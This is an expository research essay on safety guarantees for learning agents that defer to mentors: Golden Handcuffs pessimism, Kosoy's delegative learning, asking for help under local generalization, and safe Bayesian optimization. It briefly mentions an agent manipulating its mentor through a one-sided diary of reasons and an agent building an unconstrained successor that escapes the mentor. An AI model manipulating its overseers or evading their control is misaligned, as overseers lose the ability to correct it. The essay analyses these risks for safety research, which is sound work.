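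The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes worlds in which rewards can fall as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. An agent that has been earning steady rewards would gain little from an untried scheme and, as far as it knows, could lose a lot.

Value is again a discounted average of future rewards, so a reward of −L at every future step has a value of −L. At each step the agent calculates the expected value of its best policy. If this is −1 or less, it yields to a mentor. Suppose it gives probability q to receiving −L forever. The other possibilities are worth at most 1, so the value is at most

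(1 − q) · 1 − q · L,

which is −1 or less when q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,024, a probability of about 0.2% is enough to make the agent defer.

The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times, so that it can learn from them. At step t, it starts a spell of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), and the spell lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, a spell at step one million has a 1% chance of starting and lasts about 230 steps, which leaves mentors in control about 70% of the time. By step one trillion, that share has fallen to about 4%.

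Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent with its best mentor. The shortfall at each step is the amount by which the agent's value is below the value of letting that mentor take over from the agent's current position. Over T steps, the expected sum of the *squared* shortfalls is at most of the order of T^(2/3) · ln T. For any a > 0, the expected number of steps with a shortfall of at least a grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + a). The total of the shortfalls themselves can be larger, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most of the order of T^(5/6) · √(ln T), so the average shortfall still goes to zero.

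This bound includes a term that depends on w, the prior weight of the true world. For an agent with one mentor, the term is

4 · (L + 2)² · ln(1/w) · T^(2/3).

Each shortfall is at most 1, so the sum of the squared shortfalls is at most T. With L = 1,024 and w = 2^−50, the term alone exceeds T until T reaches about 3 × 10²⁴, so the bound gives no information before then. Even afterwards it doesn't rule out traps, because the shortfall, like asymptotic optimality, counts only what the agent can still achieve from its present position.

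The weight of the true world also appears in the bound on safety deferrals, the steps at which the agent's expected value is −1 or less. Their expected number, over all time, is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w).

With L = 1,024, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^−50, this is 1,024 × 100 × 34.66, or about 3.5 million steps. At one step per second, the mentor would be needed for up to 41 days in total. The proof uses a lemma about forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on the true world never giving a negative reward. Whenever the agent expects one and none comes, the models that predicted it lose weight relative to the true world. This can't go on indefinitely if the true world starts with positive weight.

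If the true world has zero weight, ln(1/w) is infinite and both bounds are vacuous. The agent might then keep deferring forever. Cohen argues in *Safety cases for Pessimism* that an overly pessimistic agent fails gracefully, not catastrophically. That is fair when a mentor is always available and has time to act, but not when an agent hands over the controls of an aircraft every few seconds.

### Why the safety theorem does not need the true world

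The safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognize from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, then the agent never takes an action that completes E until one of its mentors has done so.

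The prior is a mixture of all programs that could be generating the agent's observations and rewards. For each program, the mixture also contains a modified copy, built like the modified world in the 2020 proof except that the reward from E onwards is −L instead of zero. The copy needs only a fixed number of extra bits, plus those required to recognize E, so its weight is at least a fixed fraction of the original's.

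Suppose an action would complete E for the first time. Every program that fits the record so far has a twin that fits equally well and predicts −L from now on, so the twins together have at least that same fixed fraction of the posterior. If L is large enough, the action's value is therefore −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when its best action has a value above −1, so it never chooses this one.

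The 2020 proof copied only the true world, so the copy's weight depended on the true world's weight. This proof pairs every program with a copy and uses only the universality of the prior, so it holds whichever programs are true, and even if none is.

The plant from the earlier example shows how this works with false models. The agent has a 1% model and a 10% model, neither of which includes the trigger that makes running the plant harmful. Designers now put 0.1% of each model's weight on a twin that predicts −L forever once the trigger appears. After 100 harmless days, the twins still have exactly 0.1% of the posterior because they have made the same predictions as the originals. On day 101 the trigger appears. With L = 2,000, the agent's expected value is at most 0.999 − 2, or −1.001, so it hands over to the mentor, and the plant is safe only if the mentor knows to switch it off. All four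 models are false, even the twins, because the real plant causes harm rather than giving a reward of −2,000.

The four results make different demands:

| Result | The true world | The mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy: regret and deferrals | Must be one of N hypotheses, paired with the true mentor | Never enters a trap, and takes an optimal action with probability above ε, in every state |
| Golden Handcuffs: shortfall | Needs positive prior weight | Serves as the standard of comparison |
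| Golden Handcuffs: number of safety deferrals | Needs positive prior weight | No condition |
| Golden Handcuffs: safety | No condition | Never brings about E |

### The price of dropping the truth

The safety theorem covers only simple events, and even these can require many deferrals to the mentor. An agent with L = 1,024 (2^10) is protected only against events for which K(E) + C is at most 10 bits, which is very little. Raising that to 30 bits requires an L of about a billion, and the limit on deferrals rises to about 3.7 trillion steps, or 118,000 years at one step per second. Each further bit doubles both L and the limit. A real agent might defer far less often than this upper limit, but Ebtekar and Cohen agree that only experiments can show whether there is a workable balance between safety and performance.

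Designers don't have to describe the harm exactly if some simple, new event always precedes it. "The boiler's temperature reading is above 200 degrees" is a much shorter description than "the boiler has injured someone". If the boiler can't injure anyone below 200 degrees, preventing the agent from causing the first event also prevents the second. If the mentors themselves are short programs, which human mentors are not, E can even be "an action that no mentor would ever take", and the agent then never takes such an action.

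The theorem rules out actions that *complete* E, meaning that the record up to and including the action already shows that E has occurred. "The agent opened the valve while the reading was above 200" is such an event. An explosion is not, because it first appears in the observation that follows the action. In that case, the theorem guarantees only that the agent hands over to a mentor after the explosion. Whether the agent foresees the explosion depends on how accurate its predictions are, which again depends on the weight of the true world. The theorem does not cover harm that never appears in the record.

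Finally, the prior is uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the 2020 paper shows how to adapt such a prior to events that a program can recognize quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. A practical agent would need a smaller class of models that still contains the twins. Building one seems easier than building a class that contains the truth, since designers can add a twin to each model without knowing which model is right. They would still have to choose which events the twins detect.

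The agent can't tell good new events from bad ones, so it also avoids simple beneficial events that no mentor has brought about, including achievements beyond the mentors' ability. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who takes over from the original agent might be unable to stop that successor.

### What coverage demands

Coverage and realizability can each hold without the other. In the plant example, a mentor who always switches the plant off at the trigger provides coverage even though every model is false. A reckless mentor fails to provide it even if the agent's hypotheses include the true world and an exact model of that mentor.

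Kosoy's theorem requires both assumptions, so this independence doesn't reduce what must be assumed. In the Golden Handcuffs safety theorem, coverage does replace realizability. The mentors' behaviour must belong to the set of policies that never bring about E, and E must belong to the set of simple events, but the world no longer has to belong to a class.

On familiar tasks, a mentor can act well without knowing the true world. Pilots can land an aircraft safely without predicting the airflow over its wings. They need only act well in the situations that arise, and others can watch them do it. For such tasks, coverage is a weaker assumption than realizability and easier to check, so a sceptic's objection that realizability has merely moved from the machine to the human is too strong.

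The objection is much stronger for tasks that nobody has done before. There is no record to consult, and knowing which actions are disastrous may take as much understanding as building a correct model. Coverage then comes close to restating realizability, with the mentor's knowledge in place of the agent's hypotheses.

### Checking a mentor in advance

People can help make coverage true by training mentors, giving them more time, or removing the most dangerous actions from the controls. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about a program's behaviour, could allow more adventurous mentors. This would work only for mentors that are themselves programs.

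The obvious way to check a human mentor is by their track record. If a mentor has taken 10,000 actions without a disaster, a standard test at the 5% level rules out disaster rates above about 3 in 10,000. A mentor with that rate would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster in the next 10,000 actions. Kosoy's theorem requires a rate of exactly zero in every state, which no finite record can establish.

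Checking that the mentor shows the good actions is a different task, and statisticians have studied a similar one. A hospital might want to use records of past prescriptions to estimate how well a new treatment rule would work. The records help only where doctors sometimes did what the new rule would do. This condition is called positivity or overlap, and *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) defines it as every kind of case having a probability above zero of receiving each action.

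An overlap test looks for violations. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) describes the task as finding regions of the data where at least one treatment is missing. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) considers only the actions that the new policy might take and looks for the region where past behaviour gave each of them a probability above ε.

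Kosoy's condition on good actions has the same form, with the optimal policy as the new policy. But testers must know the new policy to run the test, and nobody knows the optimal policy in advance. Overseers can therefore use overlap tests to check whether a proposed plan stays within what the mentor has done, but not whether the mentor's habits include the best action.

*Optimal Policy Learning with Observational Data in Multi-Action Scenarios* (2024) stresses that overlap is a matter of degree, which people can measure and test. But they have to measure it from a sample, which can miss actions the mentor sometimes takes. If a mentor takes an action 2% of the time, there is a 13% chance that 100 recorded decisions won't include it. A statistical model can also make the opposite mistake and assign a positive probability to an action in situations where the mentor never takes it.

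*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a health study on quitting smoking. The estimated probabilities of quitting ranged from 0.044 to 0.759 and overlapped well between those who quit and those who did not. The paper treats this as evidence of practical overlap in the sample but not as proof of overlap in the population. It adds that poor overlap in a sample doesn't prove that overlap fails in the population either.

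*DOLCE* (2025) explains that the data contain no information about rewards where overlap fails completely. A common remedy is to leave out the cases without overlap, but this changes the population that the estimate describes. The remedy is a poor one for judging a safety guarantee, because the agent is most likely to need a mentor in unfamiliar cases.

### Failures that a good record can hide

Suppose an operator checks for the smell of gas each day and opens a valve only if there is none. Gas is present on 10% of days. The agent's record contains instrument readings but no smells, and after 1,000 days it shows about 900 openings, none of them harmful. The operator passes both checks, with a perfect safety record and a 90% probability of opening the valve. An agent that learns from this record to open the valve every day causes harm on one day in ten, and the record contains no warning of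 this.

In Kosoy's theory, the true mentor is now missing from the hypotheses, because each hypothesis describes a mentor whose choices depend only on the state the agent sees. The Golden Handcuffs theorem remains true but doesn't help, because "the valve is open" isn't a new event, and a program that reads the record can't detect "the valve is open while gas is present".

The natural remedy for hidden influences is to record everything the mentor might be using, but *A Review of Causal Decision Making* reports that adding variables for this purpose makes overlap harder to achieve. With 20 yes-or-no readings there are about a million possible situations, so a million recorded decisions provide an average of only one per situation.

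Coverage can also fail because the agent has changed the situation. A mentor who always keeps a tank less than half full may have an excellent record and still not know what to do after an agent has filled it to the brim. Kosoy's definition deals with this by requiring sanity in every state, including states the mentor would never have entered. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers must study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event when each takes over after other policies have acted. The deferral rules make this harder, since both agents tend to call the mentor in unfamiliar situations, where the mentor's record is least informative.

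In a discussion of her work, Kosoy accepted that a mentor who acts sanely alone may not do so when sharing control with an agent. The mentor can't see the reasoning behind the agent's actions, so can't take over and continue in the same way. She proposed that the mentor keep a diary of the reasons for each action, and that the agent do the same when it acts. A commenter replied that this captured only part of the problem, and gave the example of an AI carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor with a mentor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy answered that the mentor would never build a reactor without seeing an explanation of reactors, so the agent wouldn't either. She told Shah that the diary didn't protect well enough against manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it.

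*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* allows for "corrupt" states, which affect both the mentor and the reward signal. Kosoy's method treats such states as traps, so that the agent stays out of them. The mentor must therefore be able to avoid corruption as well as ordinary disasters.

Overseers may notice some of these failures in time, because a confused mentor can say so. Rare dangers are harder to notice. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in 100,000, and the mentor's usual response to it is disastrous. There is about a 90% chance that a record of 10,000 days will contain no such fault, in which case overseers can't use it to tell this mentor from one who knows how to respond.

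The two theorems differ in what happens after a mentor slips. Kosoy's agent may treat the mentor's action as safe from then on. The Golden Handcuffs agent has a margin if L is larger than necessary. When L is 1,000 times the required size, the agent can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences of the event, whether or not mentors have already caused some of them. This margin is useful if the event is a spill that someone can clean up, but if it is a trap, the mentor's first slip causes permanent harm.

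## Assuming that similar situations call for similar actions

Kosoy's theorem allows only finitely many states, but a self-driving car never meets exactly the same traffic twice. It has to judge whether a mentor's action in one situation will also work in a slightly different one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) bases a safety guarantee on this kind of transfer. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues that contains Heaven or Hell extends the guarantee from avoiding disaster to earning high reward. Neither guarantee needs a prior over world-models.

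### The local generalization inequality

At each step t, the agent sees a situation s, described by n numbers, and chooses an action a. Write μ_t(s, a) for the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, if none has happened before. Multiplying these probabilities over all T steps gives the agent's chance of never causing a catastrophe. The mentor follows a fixed policy m, so m(s) is the mentor's action in s. Local generalization requires a constant L such that, for all situations s and s′,

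|μ_t(s, m(s)) − μ_t(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

Here ‖s − s′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two descriptions. Both terms on the left measure safety in s, the first when the agent takes the mentor's action for s and the second when it takes the mentor's action for s′. If L is 2 and the situations are 0.001 apart, using the action for s′ adds at most 0.002 to the chance of catastrophe.

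The mentor may still switch abruptly from one action to another. A driver might overtake a lorry when the gap in oncoming traffic is 201 metres and wait when it is 199 metres. This switch satisfies the inequality as long as both choices are about equally safe when the gap is close to 200 metres.

A more familiar condition, Lipschitz continuity, requires the payoff of every action to change by at most L times the distance between two situations. Plaut and colleagues show that it implies local generalization if the mentor is optimal. Suppose that in situation s, the agent copies the mentor's action from situation s′. Because the mentor is optimal, that action was at least as safe in s′ as any other. Each action's payoff changes by at most L times the distance between s′ and s, so in s the copied action is worse than the best one by at most 2L times that distance. A careless mentor can violate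 local generalization even when payoffs are Lipschitz continuous, by acting dangerously in one situation and safely in a nearby one.

### Why the inequality is not enough by itself

In the 2024 paper, regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions to the mentor grows more slowly than T, the agent's worst-case expected regret tends to 1. In the worst case, when T is large, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This is true even if situations are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and every situation in advance.

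The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other adds a risk of L times the distance to the section's nearest edge. The safe action varies freely from section to section. The inequality holds because the mentor acts differently only in other sections, and any point in another section is at least as far away as the nearest edge. But an answer about one section gives no information about which action is safe in the next.

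Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

If there were a million sections, the wrong action would be so nearly safe that an agent that always took it would survive with a probability of at least 61%. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T.

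### An agent that asks when no relevant example is near

To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension. When there are two actions, it is the size of the largest set of situations on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. If the class allows any combination of actions across 10,000 sections, its VC dimension is 10,000. For policies of the form "run the plant if the reading is below θ", it is 1, because no such policy stops the plant at a low reading and runs it at a higher one.

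A low VC dimension isn't enough if an adversary chooses the situations. The adversary can always pick a reading between the highest at which the mentor is known to run the plant and the lowest at which the mentor is known to stop it, so the agent can go on making mistakes indefinitely. Threshold policies therefore have an infinite Littlestone dimension.

The theorems therefore cover classes with finite Littlestone dimension, and classes with finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth. Inputs are smooth if, for some fixed σ, the probability that an input falls in any given region is at most 1/σ times that region's probability under a fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution. With a uniform baseline and a σ of 0.01, an input falls in a region that takes up one millionth of the space with a probability of at most one in 10,000. This stops the adversary from aiming at an ever smaller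 gap.

The 2025 version of the algorithm weights each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. In a new situation, the agent picks a proposed action at random, in proportion to the weights of the policies that favour it. The agent then searches the stored examples in which the mentor took the same action. If the nearest one is more than ε from the new situation, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

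The agent also asks the mentor at random, with probability k/T at each step. After each of these answers, it divides the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor by e (about 2.7), then rescales the weights.

Suppose the mentor ran the plant at a reading of 70 and stopped it at 71.5, and the agent now proposes to run it at 71. The relevant example is the one at 70, although the other is closer. If running the plant turns out to be a mistake, local generalization limits the added risk to L times 1. The distance check thus limits the cost of each mistake, while the random questions limit the number of mistakes. If the agent is expected to make at most M mistakes, its total added risk is at most

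L · ε · M,

and the expected number of questions is at most of the order of

k + M + A · (D/ε)ⁿ,

where A is the number of actions and D is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets.

### How many questions the agent asks

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If D stays bounded, the total number of questions then grows like k. For a million steps, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and about 534,000 when n = 10. An agent that needs ten numbers to describe a situation therefore asks for help on more than half of its steps. The 2024 version had a larger exponent, (4n+1)/(4n+2), which gives about 100,000 and 720,000 questions for the same values of n.

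The bound on added risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor. For this power of T to fall to 1%, the agent needs 10⁸ steps when n = 1 and 10⁴⁴ when n = 10. The logarithmic factor makes the bound larger still. With L, σ and the VC dimension all equal to 1, the bound after a million steps is about 0.47 for n = 1 and 7.9 for n = 10. The bound for n = 10 is uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1.

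The 2025 paper also turns the safety result into one about reward. It compares an agent and a mentor who start in the same place and then act separately, so an agent in Hell has high regret if the mentor would have reached Heaven. Local generalization now requires that borrowing an action from a nearby situation change the probability of any set of next states by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

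If the agent's total added risk is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies the inequality, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1) · R. The factor of T appears because one mistake can reduce the reward by up to one unit on each remaining step. Regret therefore grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the same rate as the number of questions. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for worlds where every mistake is recoverable. Permanent mistakes therefore need not make the exponent worse if the agent can ask a mentor.

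### Where realizability returns

Plaut and colleagues themselves use the name "realizability" for the assumption that the mentor's policy lies in the known class. Without this assumption, only the √T bounds apply, and the agent may make about 1,000 more mistakes in a million steps than the best policy in the class. To keep the total added risk below L, ε would have to be below 0.001. Covering a two-dimensional space at that distance takes about a million questions, or one per step.

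The best policy in the class may also make mistakes. If it disagrees with the mentor on 1% of steps, that adds 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. With L = 1 and the ε of 0.001 that the theorem uses for n = 1, these alone raise the bound on added risk to 10. Making ε smaller doesn't solve this. The number of mistakes now grows in proportion to T, so ε would have to shrink faster than 1/T for the total risk to go to zero, and the limit on questions would then exceed T even in one dimension.

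Realizability of the mentor's policy isn't enough for a safety guarantee without local generalization either. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes. The 2024 paper proves that this is impossible in general, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

This form of realizability still requires much less than a true model of the world. The threshold class contains infinitely many policies, one for each θ, and none of them needs a prior weight. But the mentor must follow a fixed rule that depends only on what the agent sees. This excludes the operator who smells gas and one who answers differently when tired.

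Neither paper discusses how such a failure would be detected, but it seems easier to detect than a missing world-model. The limit on complexity that makes a policy class learnable also makes it possible to refute. If the class has VC dimension d, any d + 1 situations have at least one pattern of actions that none of its policies produces. Two answers are therefore enough to refute the threshold class, if the mentor stops the plant at a reading of 40 and runs it at 60. Observations rarely contradict a probabilistic world-model so conclusively.

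Designers would have to add this check, because when no policy fits, the algorithm only rescales its weights and continues. They would also need the agent to ask the mentor about a situation where the mentor departs from the class. Suppose those situations all lie in a region that the agent visits ten times in a million steps. If the agent asks at random on about 3% of steps, there is a 73% chance that it never asks there. Overseers would then depend on the distance check to reveal the problem.

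### Whether a suitable encoding need only exist

Both papers defend local generalization by pointing out that the n numbers can encode a situation in any way, not only by its physical measurements. The 2024 paper argues that some suitable encoding has to exist, but that the agent needn't know which one.

The 2025 paper gives an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, an encoding by size alone might violate the inequality, but the two spots would not be similar under a more nuanced encoding.

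Suppose that sending a patient home is 99.9% safe for spots up to 3 mm and 90% safe for larger ones. The mentor sends patients with the smaller spots home and orders a biopsy, which is also 99.9% safe, for the larger ones. Sending a patient with a 3.1 mm spot home because the mentor did so for a 3 mm spot adds a risk of 0.099, so L must be at least 0.99 per millimetre. For a spot of 3.001 mm, L must be at least 99, and as the sizes get closer the required L grows without limit. A designer can repair the encoding by adding 1 to the code of every spot above 3 mm, after which an L of 0.099 is enough. But the designer must already know about the jump at 3 mm, which the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor.

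If an encoding only has to exist, the assumption rules out almost nothing. Plaut and colleagues assume the set of situations is countable, so an encoding could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any two different situations are then at least 1 apart, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality holds with L = 1 for every mentor and every possible payoff.

However, when ε is below 1, an agent using this encoding treats every new situation as unfamiliar, so it asks about all of them. Raising ε to 1 or more makes it ask less often, but the limit on the added risk of a single mistake is then at least 1, and a limit that high offers no protection.

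Stretching an encoding doesn't help, because doubling all distances halves L and doubles D, so the product L · D stays the same. If this product is 10 and designers want to limit the added risk of each mistake to 0.01, the agent needs on the order of 1,000ⁿ examples for each action, which is a thousand in one dimension, a million in two and a billion in three. Adding readings so that the encoding misses fewer important differences also raises n. Going from 10 readings to 20 increases the number of questions in a million steps from 534,000 to 720,000.

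The substance of the assumption is therefore in the distances the agent computes. Plaut and colleagues say the agent only needs to find the distance to its nearest relevant example, which they consider easier than constructing a full encoding. But they concede that their algorithm must compute these distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call "a major open problem".

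A distance measure has an advantage over a world-model because its errors matter mainly in one direction. If it places similar situations far apart, the agent asks unnecessary questions. The guarantee fails only if it places situations close together that call for different actions. Designers can therefore choose a cautious measure without having a correct model of the world, as long as the mentor has time for the extra questions. This may be practical when a situation is described by a few physical readings. For open-ended tasks, a measure that reflects every important difference without placing all situations far apart would require much of the knowledge in a correct model, so assuming local generalization comes close to restating realizability.

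### Similarity without a mentor

The agent can't always ask somebody, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lets it safely do nothing instead. At each step, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy's reward is Lipschitz in the situation and positive in one fully familiar situation. Unlike the agents above, this one observes a noisy version of its reward whenever it acts.

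Such an agent can expand carefully from familiar situations, but Liaw and Plaut prove that it can't learn safely if every new situation is far from them. Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, each at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. In one world, acting always gives a reward of 1. In another, the reward is 1 minus the distance, or −999. The two worlds agree in the familiar situation, and both satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The problem has the same structure as Heaven or Hell, because an agent that acts even once loses 999 in the second world, while an agent that never acts misses out on 1,000 in the first.

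They give an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero when situations are drawn from any fixed distribution. It acts only within a trusted region, which is larger for longer horizons, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. The bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does with the mentor.

### A norm that nobody can bound

Engineers who tune machines automatically have had to decide which regularity conditions to trust. They test controller settings on real hardware to find the one that performs best, but performance must not fall below a safety threshold h in any test. Safe Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to predict the unknown performance function f. SafeOpt, a popular algorithm from 2015, starts with a setting known to be safe and tries a new one only if even a pessimistic prediction of its performance stays above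 h.

The usual margins of error assume that the function f belongs to a particular space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. They also assume that the user knows an upper limit on f's norm in that space, a number that grows as f becomes larger or rougher. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) say that the first assumption is often qualitatively mild, since many such spaces contain functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. The assumption can still fail if the user misjudges how quickly f varies.

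They find the limit on the norm much harder to justify. They review the known formulas for the norm and conclude that none converts realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the proper margin with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations.

The two assumptions are also connected. If f lies just outside the space, functions inside it can approximate f as closely as one likes, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves. A Bayesian has a similar problem, because it is easier to assume that the true world has *some* positive prior weight than to say how much.

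Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when the limit is wrong. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. When SafeOpt used proper margins, they set it to allow a 1% chance of failure. They also tested their own algorithm, LoSBO, which doesn't use the norm for safety. In the table, final performance is the share of the possible gain above the threshold that the algorithm achieved.

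| Method | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Exploration never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
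| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With the norm limit at 2.5, the failure rate over all functions was below the promised 1%, but on one function it was more than 13%. Someone who looked only at the average would have thought the guarantee was working. Setting the limit too high kept every run safe but often left the algorithm unable to explore at all.

### Replacing the norm with a slope

SafeOpt already assumed a known limit L on how steeply f can change. LoSBO relies for its safety on this limit and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a value y at setting x, it counts another setting x′ as safe if

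y − E − L · ‖x − x′‖ ≥ h.

The true value at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L times the distance. If y is 0.5, E is 0.1, L is 2 and h is 0, every setting within 0.2 of x is safe. This is certain if the limits E and L are correct, whatever model the algorithm uses to choose its next test. But if the true slope can reach 4, performance at the edge of that range can be as low as −0.4, which is unsafe.

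LoSBO's perfect record in the experiment doesn't show that users can find L in practice. Fiedler and colleagues set L to 1.1 times the steepest slope of each true function on a fine grid, which nobody could do with an unknown function. They also warn against estimating L during the tests, since those tests already have to be safe.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue for the slope limit because engineers understand it. They suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended the method to several safety constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car. The car drove one lap with each setting. The controller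 improved, and the car neither left the track nor violated any other constraint. This is encouraging, though a slope limit that was slightly too low could have produced the same result.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) keep the norm and estimate it from data. Their algorithm generates random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses the largest norms among them to set the limit. By their theorem, 64 random functions are enough to be 99% confident that the limit has at least a 90% probability of being high enough.

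Tokmak and colleagues need so few random functions because they make a new assumption, that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Kosoy's proposal to train a predictor on synthetic worlds relied on a similar idea, that the real world is one more sample from the designers' prior. Tokmak and colleagues tested their algorithm successfully in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum. But their assumption is still a form of realizability, about the norm instead of the whole function, and engineers would probably find it harder to judge than a maximum slope.

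### The five questions applied to similarity

The guarantees with a mentor require that the mentor's policy lie in the known class and that the payoffs satisfy the inequality for the distances the agent computes. If the class has only a finite VC dimension, the inputs must also be smooth. These guarantees don't require the true world to be in any set of world-models.

The plant with the hidden trigger shows that neither local generalization nor realizability of the world-model implies the other. Suppose the trigger pushes a reading far above its usual range, and the mentor stops the plant whenever that reading is high. An agent that proposes to run the plant then finds no nearby example of the mentor running it, so it asks. Local generalization can therefore hold even when every world-model is false. If the trigger barely changes any reading, the agent may run the plant without asking, even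 if somebody has written down a true model of the plant.

People can sometimes make the inequality true. They can limit a vehicle's speed or fit a valve that opens slowly, so that small differences have small effects. They can also measure slopes in a simulator before deployment. This is much harder for an agent that acts on written instructions. Adding "not" to an instruction changes it very little by most measures of wording, but can reverse the correct action.

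Whether a violation gives any warning depends on what the agent observes. In safe Bayesian optimization, two measurements can refute an assumed limit on the slope. If settings 0.1 apart give values of 0.5 and 0.1, and each measurement is off by at most 0.05, the slope must be at least 3 somewhere between them. The agents that Plaut and colleagues describe never observe payoffs, only the mentor's actions. Plaut and colleagues point out that, in their model of avoiding catastrophe, the distribution of the agent's situations and actions therefore does not depend on the payoffs, and they use this to prove their bounds for all suitable payoffs at once. For the same reason, no record of situations and actions can reveal a violation of the inequality, so there is no warning unless overseers notice a near miss.

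The bounds worsen gradually if the designers underestimate L. The algorithm doesn't use L, so if the true value is twice their estimate, the bound on added risk doubles and the number of questions stays the same. But if risk jumps suddenly, no value of L is large enough, and a borrowed action can be fatal even when the nearest example is only 0.001 away.

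## Assuming that mistakes can be undone

Recoverability is the assumption that no single action permanently lowers what can still be achieved. If it holds, an agent can learn what works by trying things, and it needs neither a mentor nor a true world-model to avoid permanent harm. Plaut and colleagues describe this assumption as the most common way of dealing with problems like Heaven or Hell, and they argue that nearly all of learning theory relies on it, openly or tacitly.

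### Resets, exits and a kinder measure of regret

Some proofs assume that somebody resets the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Others assume that the world is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other state. A third group makes no such assumption about the world and instead redefines regret to compare the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up.

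Heaven or Hell shows how these approaches differ. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and the agent guesses wrong at the start of a run of 10,000 steps. With a reset every 100 steps, it loses 100 units of reward, remembers its mistake and goes to Heaven from then on. If Hell instead has an exit that takes 100 steps on average to reach, an agent that knows the way out also loses about 100. Without a reset or an exit, the agent loses all 10,000. But if regret counts only what the agent can still achieve from its present position, regret is zero at every step after the first, and the agent counts as a success.

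The third version therefore holds in every environment, including those with traps, so it isn't really an assumption about the world and gives no protection against traps. The meaning of a guarantee of "vanishing regret" depends on whose path the comparison policy follows. If it follows the agent's path, the guarantee can hold even if the agent did irreparable damage on the first day.

### Learning well when every hypothesis is false

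Resets and exits help substantially. When mistakes do little harm, an agent can have an agnostic guarantee, which holds even if none of the agent's hypotheses is true.

In the standard problem, each of N policies recommends an action in every round. The agent follows one recommendation and then finds out which recommendations were errors. Freund and Schapire's Hedge algorithm starts with equal weights on all the policies. Whenever a policy errs, the algorithm multiplies that policy's weight by e^(−η), where η is a small number called the learning rate. In each round, the agent picks a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight.

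With η = √(8 ln N / T), the agent's expected number of errors over T rounds exceeds that of any single policy by at most

√(T ln N / 2),

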